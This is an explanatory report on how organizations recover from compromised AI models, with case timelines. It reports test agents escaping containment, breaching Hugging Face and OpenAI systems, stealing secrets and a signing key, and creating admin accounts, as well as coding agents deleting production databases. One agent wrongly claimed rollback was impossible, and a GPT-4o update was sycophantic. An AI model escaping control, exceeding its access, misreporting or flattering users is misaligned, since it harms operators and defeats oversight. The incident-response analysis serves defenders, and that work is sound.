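# Recovering from a compromised AI model: how long it takes and which designs shorten it

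## What does recovering from a compromised model involve?

Recovering from a compromised AI model means getting an organization back to systems it can trust after it learns that a model it relied on had hidden harmful behavior or pursued aims nobody gave it. Most of the methods come from computer security, where responders have long experience of removing intruders from networks. AI adds a difficulty because a model that has worked for months also leaves behind a lot of good work, and by then the organization depends on it.

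Suppose a software company has used one AI agent for six months to write code on developers' laptops, run automated builds and administer its cloud servers. Then the supplier announces that the agent's model has a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that somebody planted to appear only when a particular trigger is present. Nothing has visibly gone wrong, and nobody at the company knows whether the trigger ever came up. But the agent has made several thousand changes to the code, it has passwords for most of the servers, and other teams have built on what it wrote.

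*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyzes a similar deployment, but with the hidden rule in an add-on or a shared memory record instead of the model. Both cases are hypothetical. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no released model in which investigators had confirmed a backdoor in the weights. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents did not involve such a backdoor either.

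A *model* is a trained network, stored as a large file of numbers called weights, that turns input text into output text. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, credentials and memory so that it can act on systems. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that an agent works in a loop, in which it acts, observes the result and uses that result to choose its next action, causing side effects outside the model along the way. An *artifact* is anything the agent produced or changed that outlasts its run, such as code, data, settings, accounts, documents or memory entries. The company may be able to switch the model off in minutes, but recovery takes much longer because every artifact is still there afterwards.

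A model is *compromised*, as the term is used here, when the organization can trust neither what it did nor what it would do next. Someone may have planted a backdoor in it, or it may be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its operator did not intend and nobody planted. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor gives investigators a supply chain to trace and a trigger to reconstruct, while checks on where the weights came from may reveal nothing about a misaligned model. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction, and in May 2026 the agency was still planning its guidance for both. The two kinds of compromised model would probably fall under different guidance in that scheme, although the company has to do much the same cleanup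 for either.

Little research addresses recovery. Truong-Le and colleagues sorted 452 safeguards from the literature on attacks against agents. Of these, 247 aim to prevent an attack, 14 repair compromised state, and 2 count as recovery. Recovery practices therefore have to come largely from conventional incident response.

### From stopping the model to resuming work

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) covers containing an incident, estimating its size, removing the cause, restoring systems, checking them and declaring the end. For a compromised model, this involves five tasks: stopping the model, establishing what it affected, reversing the effects or rebuilding, verifying the result, and resuming operation.

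Stopping the model involves cutting off its access as well as ending its process. Matsuoka would have the company revoke the credentials of the agent and the automation around it, block outgoing traffic, turn off synchronization and make shared storage read-only. These steps work even while the trigger is unknown. The company needs a list of every place the agent runs and a person with the authority to shut it down everywhere at once. Stopping the model fixes the end of the *suspect period*, the time from the model's first possible harmful act to the moment it stopped. Preserving evidence can delay containment. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, advises responders to make forensic copies first, including copies of the model weights, but the agent may still be acting while they do so. Revoking the credentials before copying reduces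 this risk and leaves disks and memory largely unchanged.

Investigators need logs to establish what the model touched and list the suspect artifacts. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre has a usable checklist for AI incidents, covering which users, sessions and records were involved, which tools were used and what they did, whether data left the organization, and whether anyone or anything changed the configuration. NIST rates estimating an incident's magnitude among the most challenging parts of incident response, and warns that a superficial job lets the incident continue on systems nobody examined. Agents make this harder because one artifact can influence others, its descendants. For example, a memory entry may shape a later document, which someone then copies into a settings file. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures a rollback's completeness only over the descendants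 that investigators discovered, so a rollback can score perfectly and still miss others. The survey also advises quarantining suspect items and recording their lineage before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find further items.

To repair the damage, the company can then return a system to an earlier saved state (*rollback*), offset an action it cannot reverse with a new one, such as a refund for a payment (*compensating action*), or recreate the system from trusted sources (*clean rebuild*). Even a planned rollback requires more than the old prompt. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the earlier configuration, tool versions, routing state and possibly a snapshot of memory, plus compensating transactions for whatever the agent wrote to outside systems. It also notes that some side effects cannot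 be reversed. For memories and search indexes, Matsuoka prefers rebuilding from records of known origin to restoring an opaque database, which may contain the entry the company wants to remove.

Restored systems can run and still be compromised. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical factory where restoring the newest backup first may bring production software back quickly but reuse compromised credentials. Even a plan that restores everything in the right order may lack proof that the backup was clean. Verification therefore needs tests and reference copies that the agent did not influence. NIST calls for checking backups before they are used and restored systems before they go back into production.

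Someone has to take responsibility for the decision to resume. The nearest large precedent is the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, in which intruders placed a backdoor in widely used network-monitoring software. *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, made reconnection to the internet depend on senior leaders' confidence in the work so far, and warned that findings along the way could add further steps. For agents, Matsuoka recommends restoring network and messaging access gradually. Work can also resume with a different model, or without one.

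### How long it takes, in principle

People planning for ordinary outages set two targets. The *recovery time objective* is how long the organization can tolerate being without a system, such as four hours for a shop's payment service. NIST's *RPO* glossary entry defines the *recovery point objective* as the point in time to which an organization must recover its data after an outage, so a company that can tolerate losing one day of work needs at least a nightly backup. *Recovery time*, by contrast, is the actual interval from discovery until the organization again runs on systems it has reason to trust.

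Security teams also measure *dwell time*, how long an intruder goes unnoticed. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security firm's investigations, puts the global median at 14 days in 2025, up from 11. Six months is about thirteen times that. Dwell time undermines a recovery point objective because last night's backup can meet the objective and still contain everything the intruder changed.

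A rough model of recovery time has four terms:

> recovery time = time to stop + time to scope + longest repair job + time to verify

The repair jobs run in parallel, which is why only the longest one counts, and each takes

> (suspect items × time per item) ÷ people or machines

Suppose the company has 15 engineers to review 6,000 code changes, at half an hour each. That is 3,000 hours of work, or 25 working days for the team. Meanwhile, two administrators replace 300 credentials at ten minutes each, which takes them about three days. If stopping takes an hour, scoping ten working days and verification five, the company recovers in about 40 working days. These figures are invented, but they show what would shorten the recovery. Adding administrators would not help, because the review takes longer than replacing the credentials. Adding another 15 engineers would save twelve and a half days.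 Evidence that half the changes need no review would save the same time without any hiring, which is a good reason not to rush scoping.

The formula underestimates recovery time when jobs depend on one another. CISA told agencies to carry out its SolarWinds steps in the order listed. One step was to reset the account behind a network's login tickets twice, starting the second reset only after the first had finished. Extra staff do not shorten a wait like that. In such cases, the longest chain of dependent jobs replaces the longest single job in the formula. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD/M365 Compromise* told leaders to expect several days off the internet for the eviction alone. Items that fail a check also go back for repair, and the formula's last two terms are then counted again.

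Much of what goes into the formula is settled before anyone discovers the compromise. The number of suspect items depends on where the agent could write, and the time each item takes depends on what the logs recorded. This is presumably why *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends that organizations specify recovery when they deploy an agent, and that evaluators judge agent platforms partly on whether recovery time is acceptable.

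### Why it differs from reverting a faulty release

Software teams routinely revert bad releases. If errors climb after a new version goes out on Tuesday, the team can redeploy Monday's version within the hour. This is quick because the team knows when the fault began, the previous version is known to have worked, and little has happened since the release.

Unless the company has evidence to narrow the suspect period, it covers the whole deployment, because the agent's very first action could have been harmful. For an agent deployed six months ago, the *clean point*, the latest saved state that the company knows to predate any influence of the model, is therefore six months old, if the company kept a copy that long. Restoring it would discard half a year of orders, customer records and features, and would reopen every security hole the company has patched since. This may be bearable for a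 system that rarely changes, but a six-month-old copy of a customer database is close to useless.

Good and bad changes are also mixed together, often in the same file, so a restore can succeed completely and still remove work that people wanted. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment that shows this. The researchers corrupted an agent's stored state, included one legitimate update in each test, and restored the state from backup. Every successful restore also removed the legitimate update. The loss was exactly one update because each test included only one. In normal work, the median session changed one stored object, and averages ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 across types of use. These figures shouldn't be multiplied out to six months, because repeated changes to the same object may collapse into one.

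An agent that administers servers may also have set up the logging, written the backup script and drafted the tests that would now certify the repaired code. When a company reverts an ordinary release, these tools are independent of the fault, but here they may be artifacts of the compromised agent. In the same experiments, backups that the agent could reach were good enough against ordinary corruption, but only protected storage survived an attack that also destroyed those backups. The researchers recovered working, byte-identical copies from protected storage in all eight attacks they tried. SolarWinds responders also had to work around systems they couldn't trust, and CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told the worst-hit organizations not to discuss their plans over any compromised system. Another AI can help read a large volume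 of logs, but the Coalition for Secure AI cautions that AI forensic tools can themselves become targets and suggests running them in isolation.

The agent's output may also have become training data. Suppose the company fine-tuned a customer-support model on documentation the agent wrote. Reverting the agent would not change the support model. The Coalition for Secure AI asks organizations to track which user inputs enter training sets and what effect they have. Tracking agent output in the same way would show the company which models to check. Without those records, it would have to suspect every model it had trained on internal data since deploying the agent.

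### Three cases that need different amounts of unwinding

All of this is necessary only when the model itself is untrustworthy. Many AI incidents are much smaller, and responding to them in the same way would be wasteful.

The mildest case is a visible mistake by a sound model. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted his production database during a code freeze. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back. The harm was obvious and its time was known, so the clean point was just before it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* compares this with a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to create a folder, assumed the command had succeeded, and lost a user's files by moving them there one by one. The agent could not undo this when asked, because its record of where the files were did not match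 the disk. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should rely on controls outside the agent, since the failure that caused the damage also undermines the repair. Even a sound model is a poor judge of its own mistakes, but its other work can still be trusted, so nobody has to review six months of code.

Recovery takes more work when malicious input, such as text in an email or web page, has hijacked a sound model. The suspect period starts when the input reached the agent, which investigators can often date if the logs are good. They then have to undo what the agent did from then on and remove whatever the input left behind. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends resetting memory and quarantining the data source. Investigators also need to check the agent's settings. Matsuoka describes an incident in May 2026 in which malicious software packages wrote startup hooks into coding agents' configuration,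 where neither clearing the conversation history nor replacing the model would have removed them. Because the weights were not at fault, the company can keep using the model once the rest of the system is clean.

When the model itself is untrustworthy, the answer to the checklist question "which sessions?" is at first "all of them". Evidence can then narrow the scope, as it did after the SolarWinds compromise. In December 2020 CISA's *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise* ordered US agencies to treat every machine that the affected software monitored as compromised and to rebuild it from trusted sources. In January 2021 CISA replaced that order with different requirements for three categories of network. Agencies mainly had to upgrade networks that had never run the backdoored versions. If forensic work showed that the backdoor had made initial contact with its operators and done nothing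 more, agencies had to rebuild the monitoring system and reset its accounts. If intruders had gone further, agencies had to keep the affected machines disconnected until they had consulted CISA. An agency that could neither do forensic analysis nor hunt for known signs of the intruders had to assume a breach.

The company with the backdoored agent would like to be in the middle group. If it knows the trigger and has complete logs that were kept out of the agent's reach, it can search six months of inputs for the trigger. If the trigger never appeared, the company has a fair argument for replacing the model and the credentials and keeping most of the work. The argument is weaker than in the SolarWinds case because a model may have more than one trigger. A company with a misaligned model has no trigger to search for, so it has to evaluate the work directly.

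## How long did recovery take in real AI incidents?

The two recoveries with the most complete public timelines come from the same incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Both companies then had to stop the agents, work out what the agents had touched, and rebuild.

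Hugging Face had an outside intruder, so it could still trust what its staff and software had done before the intruder arrived. OpenAI had to clean up after its own model, which is closer to recovering from a misaligned model. However, OpenAI's model was a research prototype that only a few employees used and no customer depended on.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the agents' first access to data inside Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT firm noze's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Noticing and stopping the intrusion therefore took about 58 hours. Some reports give four and a half days because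 they count from July 9, before the agents had reached Hugging Face's servers.

Some of that time was spent waiting for a person to respond. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring connected several weak signals and identified a wider attack, but did not mark the alert as critical or page the on-call team immediately. Hugging Face said it lost valuable response time as a result. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

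Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on July 16, three days after the cutoff. By then the team had closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected. It had checked its published software and found it clean. The team had used AI models to read the log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. But the company had only begun to replace credentials more widely, and was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data.

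The wider replacement was sensible because a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the exposed secrets. The agents had encoded most of what they took, according to noze. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found by such a search, the other three quarters would have kept working. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators independently found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and warned the company, which had already replaced two of them.

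Hugging Face rebuilt far more than the servers it knew to be compromised. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organization, puts the total at roughly a third of the company's infrastructure, but doesn't say whether he means servers, clusters or computing capacity. The agents had been trying to pass a security test, and they left scattered pieces of test code that responders could not tell from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

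Rebuilding was probably faster as well as safer. Investigating leftovers takes longer the more there are, and there were thousands of events to explain. Rebuilding time depends on the number of machines, regardless of what the agents left on them, and software can do much of the work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists three measures that worked: replacing credentials in bulk, using AI to reconstruct the timeline, and running "immutable infrastructure", meaning servers that staff replace from a template instead of altering in place. The announcement of the post-mortem (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) also recommends that organizations test rapid recovery from known-good templates within a month. Members of the Hugging Face response team contributed a firsthand account, so the advice rests on more than press reports, but the alliance published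 it only two weeks after the cutoff.

A server built from a standard template holds little that would be lost in a rebuild. The agents had also been inside for less than three days, so even a week-old template would predate them. Rebuilding would help much less after a compromised model had written code for six months, because it would discard valuable work and require a copy from before those six months.

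Hugging Face also had to verify its source code, because the agents had obtained permission to change some of it. Staff inspected every repository the agents could have reached and compared published packages with their expected digests, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. They found no unauthorized change that had reached customers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Hugging Face's controls stopped its build system from running a change the agents had proposed, but OpenAI says the build system ran a small piece of the agents' code. In both accounts, the change never went into a release. It can be hard to establish exactly what ran, even with good logs on both sides.

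By July 27, two weeks after the cutoff, Lee was describing Hugging Face's rebuild as finished. The exact completion date is not public, and it is unclear when the wider replacement of credentials ended, so two weeks is a reasonable estimate for the servers but a less certain one for the whole recovery. During the first of those weeks, the company did not know whose model had attacked it, but it did not need to know this to remove the agents and rebuild.

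### OpenAI's first rebuild

OpenAI had already been through a smaller recovery by the time its agents reached Hugging Face. It had seemed to go well.

On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity test took administrator control of an internal server that supplied software packages to test environments. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The server failed late on July 4 under the volume of agent activity. On July 5, responders investigating the outage found an administrator account and other changes that nobody had authorized.

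The team took the server offline the same day, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running at 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after the team opened the incident. It no longer had the weakness the agents had used to gain control, and agents tried and failed three times that day to reach outside addresses through it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

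At 00:06 UTC on July 8, 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents found another way to reach the public internet. Later that day they began exchanging messages through the server, as earlier agents had done on the old one. OpenAI had repaired the server but was still giving the same kind of task to the same kind of model.

The cause was partly in the model. Some of the agents that resumed the messaging came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier improvised message board was in use. OpenAI later found that its training had reinforced this kind of unofficial collaboration in rare cases. Rebuilding a server could not remove that behavior from the model's weights. The people in charge of incident response also did not yet appreciate how significant the messaging was, so they had little reason to look at the model.

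In an outage report, the recovery time would have been five and a half hours, but by the definition used here, OpenAI had not recovered, because it could not yet trust the new server. The failed attempts on July 6 could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the repair worked, but they tested the new server only against methods that agents had already tried, and the agents later tried others.

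### OpenAI's second recovery

The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, early morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the active tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Before then, at 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. At 16:48 one of the agents created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

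Those hours made the cleanup larger. OpenAI has not said how many of the 956 secrets it replaced. At the ten minutes per credential assumed in the earlier example, replacing them all would take one person about 20 working days. Stopping the tests within two and a half hours of the alert would have prevented that loss. OpenAI now expects teams that are paged to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

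In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six pods (groups of running programs) that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They blocked the test from running and initially denied outside network access to everything in the research container service. Later that day, OpenAI connected its investigation with the intrusion Hugging Face had disclosed, and announced the link on July 21.

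Shutting down the model took longer than containing the systems. By July 23 staff had reported all workloads involving its family shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and *inference* (running the trained model) for the model and those derived from it. It then found another *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model from some point in training, and shut that down on July 29. The checkpoint had been little used, which is probably why it went unnoticed for six days after the family was reported shut down.

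OpenAI therefore took ten days from the alert to stop the last known version. It was in a better position than most organizations because it had built the models and controlled the computers they ran on. A company that has copied and fine-tuned a supplier's model for several teams could have the same difficulty, with a less complete inventory of its models. Stopping the derivative models was also sensible because OpenAI's findings about training suggested that they may have inherited the behavior.

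### The leftovers that let another model in

On July 19, agents running a separate test on a different internal model regained administrator access to the package server using material that earlier agents had left there. That material included a protected copy of the key the server used to sign administrators' credentials, and the means to unlock and use it. The second model came from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior.

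Earlier agents had stolen the signing key on July 13, after the first rebuild, and OpenAI did not learn of the theft until it investigated the July 19 alert. This was not strictly a failed cleanup, because nobody had yet tried to clean up after the theft. But a company that replaced a compromised model and left its files in place would be taking the same risk. Even if the new model did not share the old one's aims, it could come across something useful in those files while trying to complete its own task.

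Deleting the leftover files would have been a weak remedy, since responders would have had to find every copy, and the agents had also sent the key to an outside site. Replacing the key makes every copy useless, including those nobody has found. Responders could also have found no malicious programs running while the agents still had access, because agents with the key could issue themselves new credentials at any time. A recovery plan should therefore list the secrets an agent could have read as well as the changes it made.

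### When did OpenAI finish?

OpenAI reinstalled the servers it knew to be compromised and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its managed cloud environment, a database and the storage systems. The completion date is not public. The company has said it decides separately for each workload when to switch models back on, so the workloads may not all have resumed at once.

A service can evidently be back for some time before its users are working normally. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the newest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI had shut down the container service used for training on July 20 and later restored it with significant restrictions, on a date the paper does not give. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new environment.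 Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the security improvements.

Computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in the week after August 7. This drop should not be counted as part of the recovery, because it followed new restrictions that OpenAI imposed in response to evidence about Astra's hacking ability. On September 6 the company said some workloads had resumed under stronger controls and others were still paused.

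In another incident in September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 24, a day after OpenAI described its new defenses in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. This second pause had its own cause, so the October restart does not give an end date for the July rebuild. The new defenses show that OpenAI was still changing how it contained its models three months after the July alert.

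Almost all these dates come from OpenAI, which says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining how the models had behaved. They focused on July 7 to 13 and did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned repairs, so they could not confirm how complete the cleanup was.

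### Faster recoveries

OpenAI had withdrawn a model much more quickly the year before. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company said it was clear by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI worked carefully to keep the service stable.

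OpenAI took two to three days to notice the problem and about two more to finish the rollback. It had a previous version to return to, and the update had been live for only a few days. It also had no servers to clean, since the fault was in what the model told people. The rollback did not change the advice that users had already received, and OpenAI could not reverse whatever they had done because of it.

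When an agent deletes data, the harm is complete before anyone can intervene. The database that Replit's agent deleted in July 2025 held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Jason Lemkin discovered the deletion when he questioned the agent. No precise recovery time is public, but restoring the data took only one rollback. The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, and if he had believed it, he might have spent days re-entering the data.

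Recovery was slower in two cases from 2026 because the backups disappeared too. In February, Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website to new cloud infrastructure. The agent deleted the infrastructure of his online course platform, DataTalks.Club, including a database with two and a half years of students' work and its automatic backups. Grigorev soon noticed that the site was down and paid Amazon for a higher level of support. Amazon's staff found a surviving backup he could not see from his account, and he had the database back about 24 hours after losing it.

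In April, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The hosting provider, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume, so the deletion erased them too. The newest copy that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, could find was three months old. He and his customers started reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data about two days after the deletion.

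In both cases, most of the time went on finding a good copy and contacting someone who could access it. PocketOS also briefly experienced what it would be like to depend on an old clean copy, because its three-month-old copy lacked the reservations of customers who were already arriving. Its staff could rebuild some of these only because other companies had their own records of the same transactions. But neither Crane nor Grigorev had to wonder whether the restored data was trustworthy, because the agents had deleted it and there was no sign that they had altered it first.

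### The times compared

Each interval in the table starts at the event named in its cell, because the starting point varies between accounts.

| Case | Time to notice | Time to stop | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not public; less than 58 hours from first access to its servers | Within the same 58 hours | Known compromised servers within 3 days of the cutoff; about a third of infrastructure within 2 weeks |
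| OpenAI's package server, July 2026 | 9 days from loss of administrator control | Same day | About 5.5 hours from opening the incident; agents got around the repair 47 hours later |
| OpenAI's research systems, July 2026 | 11.5 days from the agents' return to the internet | 5.5 hours from the alert to begin stopping tests; 10 days to stop the last known version of the model | Two-week pause in some training; end of the rebuild not public |
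| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 2 to 3 days from release | Partial fix the same night; rollback began the next day | About 24 hours from the start of the rollback |
| Replit, July 2025 | No precise time public | Deletion already complete | One rollback; no precise time public |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Soon after the deletion | Deletion already complete | About 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Soon after the deletion | Deletion complete in 9 seconds | Roughly 2 days |

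There is no public case of an organization undoing the work of a backdoored model it had relied on for months. The restore times in the table are for servers, databases and model versions that had clean copies, and none includes time spent reviewing a large body of work that people wanted to keep. OpenAI's July recovery comes closest, because the company distrusted the model itself and stopped its derivatives. Its report describes extensive reviews of training and test runs but does not mention reviewing the research employees had done with the model before July 19. Two weeks is therefore better treated as a lower bound on recovery time for a long-deployed model than as an estimate.

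## What do ransomware and other large recoveries show about time?

Ransomware has produced far more recoveries to learn from than AI incidents have. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt an organization's files and demand payment for the key. They often also steal a copy to publish if the victim refuses. The victim then has to shut systems down, work out how far the intruders got, and rebuild. Recovering from a compromised model would require much of the same work. Most small and medium-sized victims say they recovered within a month. Large organizations whose servers the attackers destroyed have often needed several months, and one has needed more than two years.

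### How a ransomware recovery proceeds

The first step is isolation, which usually takes hours. CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!* tells victims to disconnect affected machines immediately, or the whole network if the attack seems widespread, and to coordinate by phone in case the intruders are reading email. At the British Library, a member of the technology team could not access the network at 07:35 on Saturday, October 28, 2023, and by 10:00 senior managers were holding a crisis meeting on WhatsApp. Much of the outage starts with isolation, because disconnecting a network stops healthy services as well as infected ones.

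Investigators also have to find out how the intruders got in, or the same method may work against the rebuilt systems. This can take weeks. The British Library's board discussed its specialists' findings on November 21. Even then, according to the library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), nobody could be certain of the entry point, because the attackers had covered their tracks and destroyed servers.

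Next, the company has to rebuild the system that controls logins, which in most large companies is Microsoft's Active Directory. It stores accounts and permissions, and other servers use it to check who is allowed in. Applications that depend on it are of little use until it works. If the company restores a version that the intruders altered, they may still have an administrator's account on everything built afterwards. Finding a good copy can take longer than installing it. The shipping company Maersk nearly had no good copy after June 2017, when NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently, wiped almost all of the roughly 150 servers that held its directory. Andy Greenberg reported in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) that one copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the attack, and that employees carried the disk to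 England.

Staff can then restore other systems, starting with those that the rest depend on. For example, an online shop's website needs its product database, and the database needs storage, so a website restored first could not take orders. CISA advises organizations to list their critical systems, and whatever those depend on, before any attack. It recommends rebuilding from standard images, which are ready-made copies of a correctly configured machine, and loading data from offline backups. The work should happen on a clean network that no infected machine can join. Copying data and obtaining equipment take time, but the worst delays come from finding out that old software will not install on new servers.

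The restored systems also need checking. Ransomware often arrives through an earlier infection, and CISA warns that the malware that delivered it may still be present when staff rebuild from backups. CISA puts the general password reset after the rebuild, presumably because an intruder who still had access could capture the new passwords. An agent's credentials can still be revoked at once, since revocation creates no new credentials for an intruder to steal.

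Finally, a designated official declares the incident over and staff reconnect the systems. Staff may then have a backlog to clear. The British Library kept receiving the printed books that publishers must deposit by law, but for months it could not catalogue or shelve them.

### How long most victims take

The most useful recent figures come from Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). Sophos, which sells security products, paid a research agency to survey 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries in early 2026. All worked at organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees that ransomware had hit in the previous 12 months. Sixteen percent said their organization had fully recovered in less than a day, and another 40 percent said within a week. A further 27 percent reported taking up to a month, 14 percent one to three months, and 3 percent three to six months.

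These figures are too optimistic for organizations whose data the attackers encrypted. They include the 41 percent of attacks that defenders stopped before encryption and another 2 percent that involved only extortion. If every organization that escaped encryption recovered within a week, only about a fifth of the others did. The true share is probably higher, because some organizations that escaped encryption will still have needed more than a week to investigate. The survey also leaves out very long recoveries, since it covers only attacks from the past year.

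IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives much longer times. According to CyberScoop (2025), IBM studied 600 organizations that had suffered data breaches of any kind between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 35 percent said they had fully recovered. Among those that had, 76 percent took more than 100 days and 2 percent took fewer than 50.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of recovery. Sophos asked how long it took to "fully recover" and let respondents decide what that meant. IBM counted an organization as recovered only if its operations were normal, customers and employees trusted it again, it had met obligations such as fines, and it had new controls against future breaches. IBM's definition is too broad for a compromised model, because a company can trust its systems again before it wins back its customers. But many of Sophos' respondents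 may have meant only that their servers were working, and recovering from a compromised model takes more than that.

Attackers usually target backups too. In *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes*, Adam analyzes an earlier (2024) Sophos survey of 2,974 victims. Attackers had tried to compromise the backups of 94 percent of them and succeeded in 57 percent of those attempts, so just over half of all victims had compromised backups. Only 26 percent of that group recovered within a week, compared with 46 percent of victims with intact backups. Digitalisation World's *Immutable backup storage plus zero trust* describes a later survey, sponsored by the backup storage seller Object First, which found that attackers had targeted backups at 96 percent of organizations hit in the previous two years.

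The difference between 26 and 46 percent probably overstates how much intact backups help. Attackers encrypted data at 85 percent of the organizations whose backups they compromised and at 52 percent of the rest, so many organizations with intact backups had less to restore. Adam also suggests that compromised backups may be a sign of generally weak defenses.

Backups don't guarantee that an organization will meet its recovery target. Object First (2026) commissioned the analyst firm Omdia to survey 700 people at organizations with 1,000 to 9,999 employees, and 64 percent reported an outage that exceeded their recovery time objective. Of the more than 900 security leaders in Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026*, 90 percent were confident of recovering within their targets, but only 28 percent of ransomware victims had recovered all their data. Veeam, which sells backup software,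 notes that these two figures measure different things.

None of these surveys is good evidence of a trend. Veeam (2025) reported that only 10 percent of victims had recovered more than 90 percent of their data, so the 28 percent with a full recovery a year later would be a large improvement. But Omdia found that the share of victims recovering at least three quarters of their data fell from 57 percent in 2024 to 39 percent in 2026. Differences in samples or questions probably explain the conflict.

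### The large cases

The best-known recoveries are larger and slower than most of those in the surveys. They are a poor guide to the average because the press favors disasters, but for a company with tens of thousands of computers, they are probably a better guide than a survey that excludes organizations with more than 5,000 employees. Recovery times in the table start on the day each organization discovered the attack or shut down its systems.

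| Case | Partly running | Fully restored |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk, shipping, June 2017 | Servers and PCs reinstalled in 10 days | About 2 months, including software |
| Ireland's health service, May 2021 | About three quarters of servers decrypted within 6 weeks | All servers and 99% of applications after 130 days |
| British Library, October 2023 | Catalogue searchable after 79 days | Still incomplete after 29 months |
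| Change Healthcare, US medical claims, February 2024 | Pharmacy claims after about 2 weeks | Main claims service after about 9 months |
| Marks and Spencer, retail, April 2025 | Some online orders after about 7 weeks | Click-and-collect after about 16 weeks |
| Jaguar Land Rover, cars, September 2025 | Production began restarting after 5 weeks | Normal output after about 11 weeks |
| Stryker, medical devices, March 2026 | Most manufacturing after 15 days | Manufacturing, ordering and distribution by day 29 |

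Companies often publicly report only the earlier recovery date. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. But Greenberg found that some staff went on working day and night for nearly two months to rebuild the software. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and still had to rebuild much of the platform.

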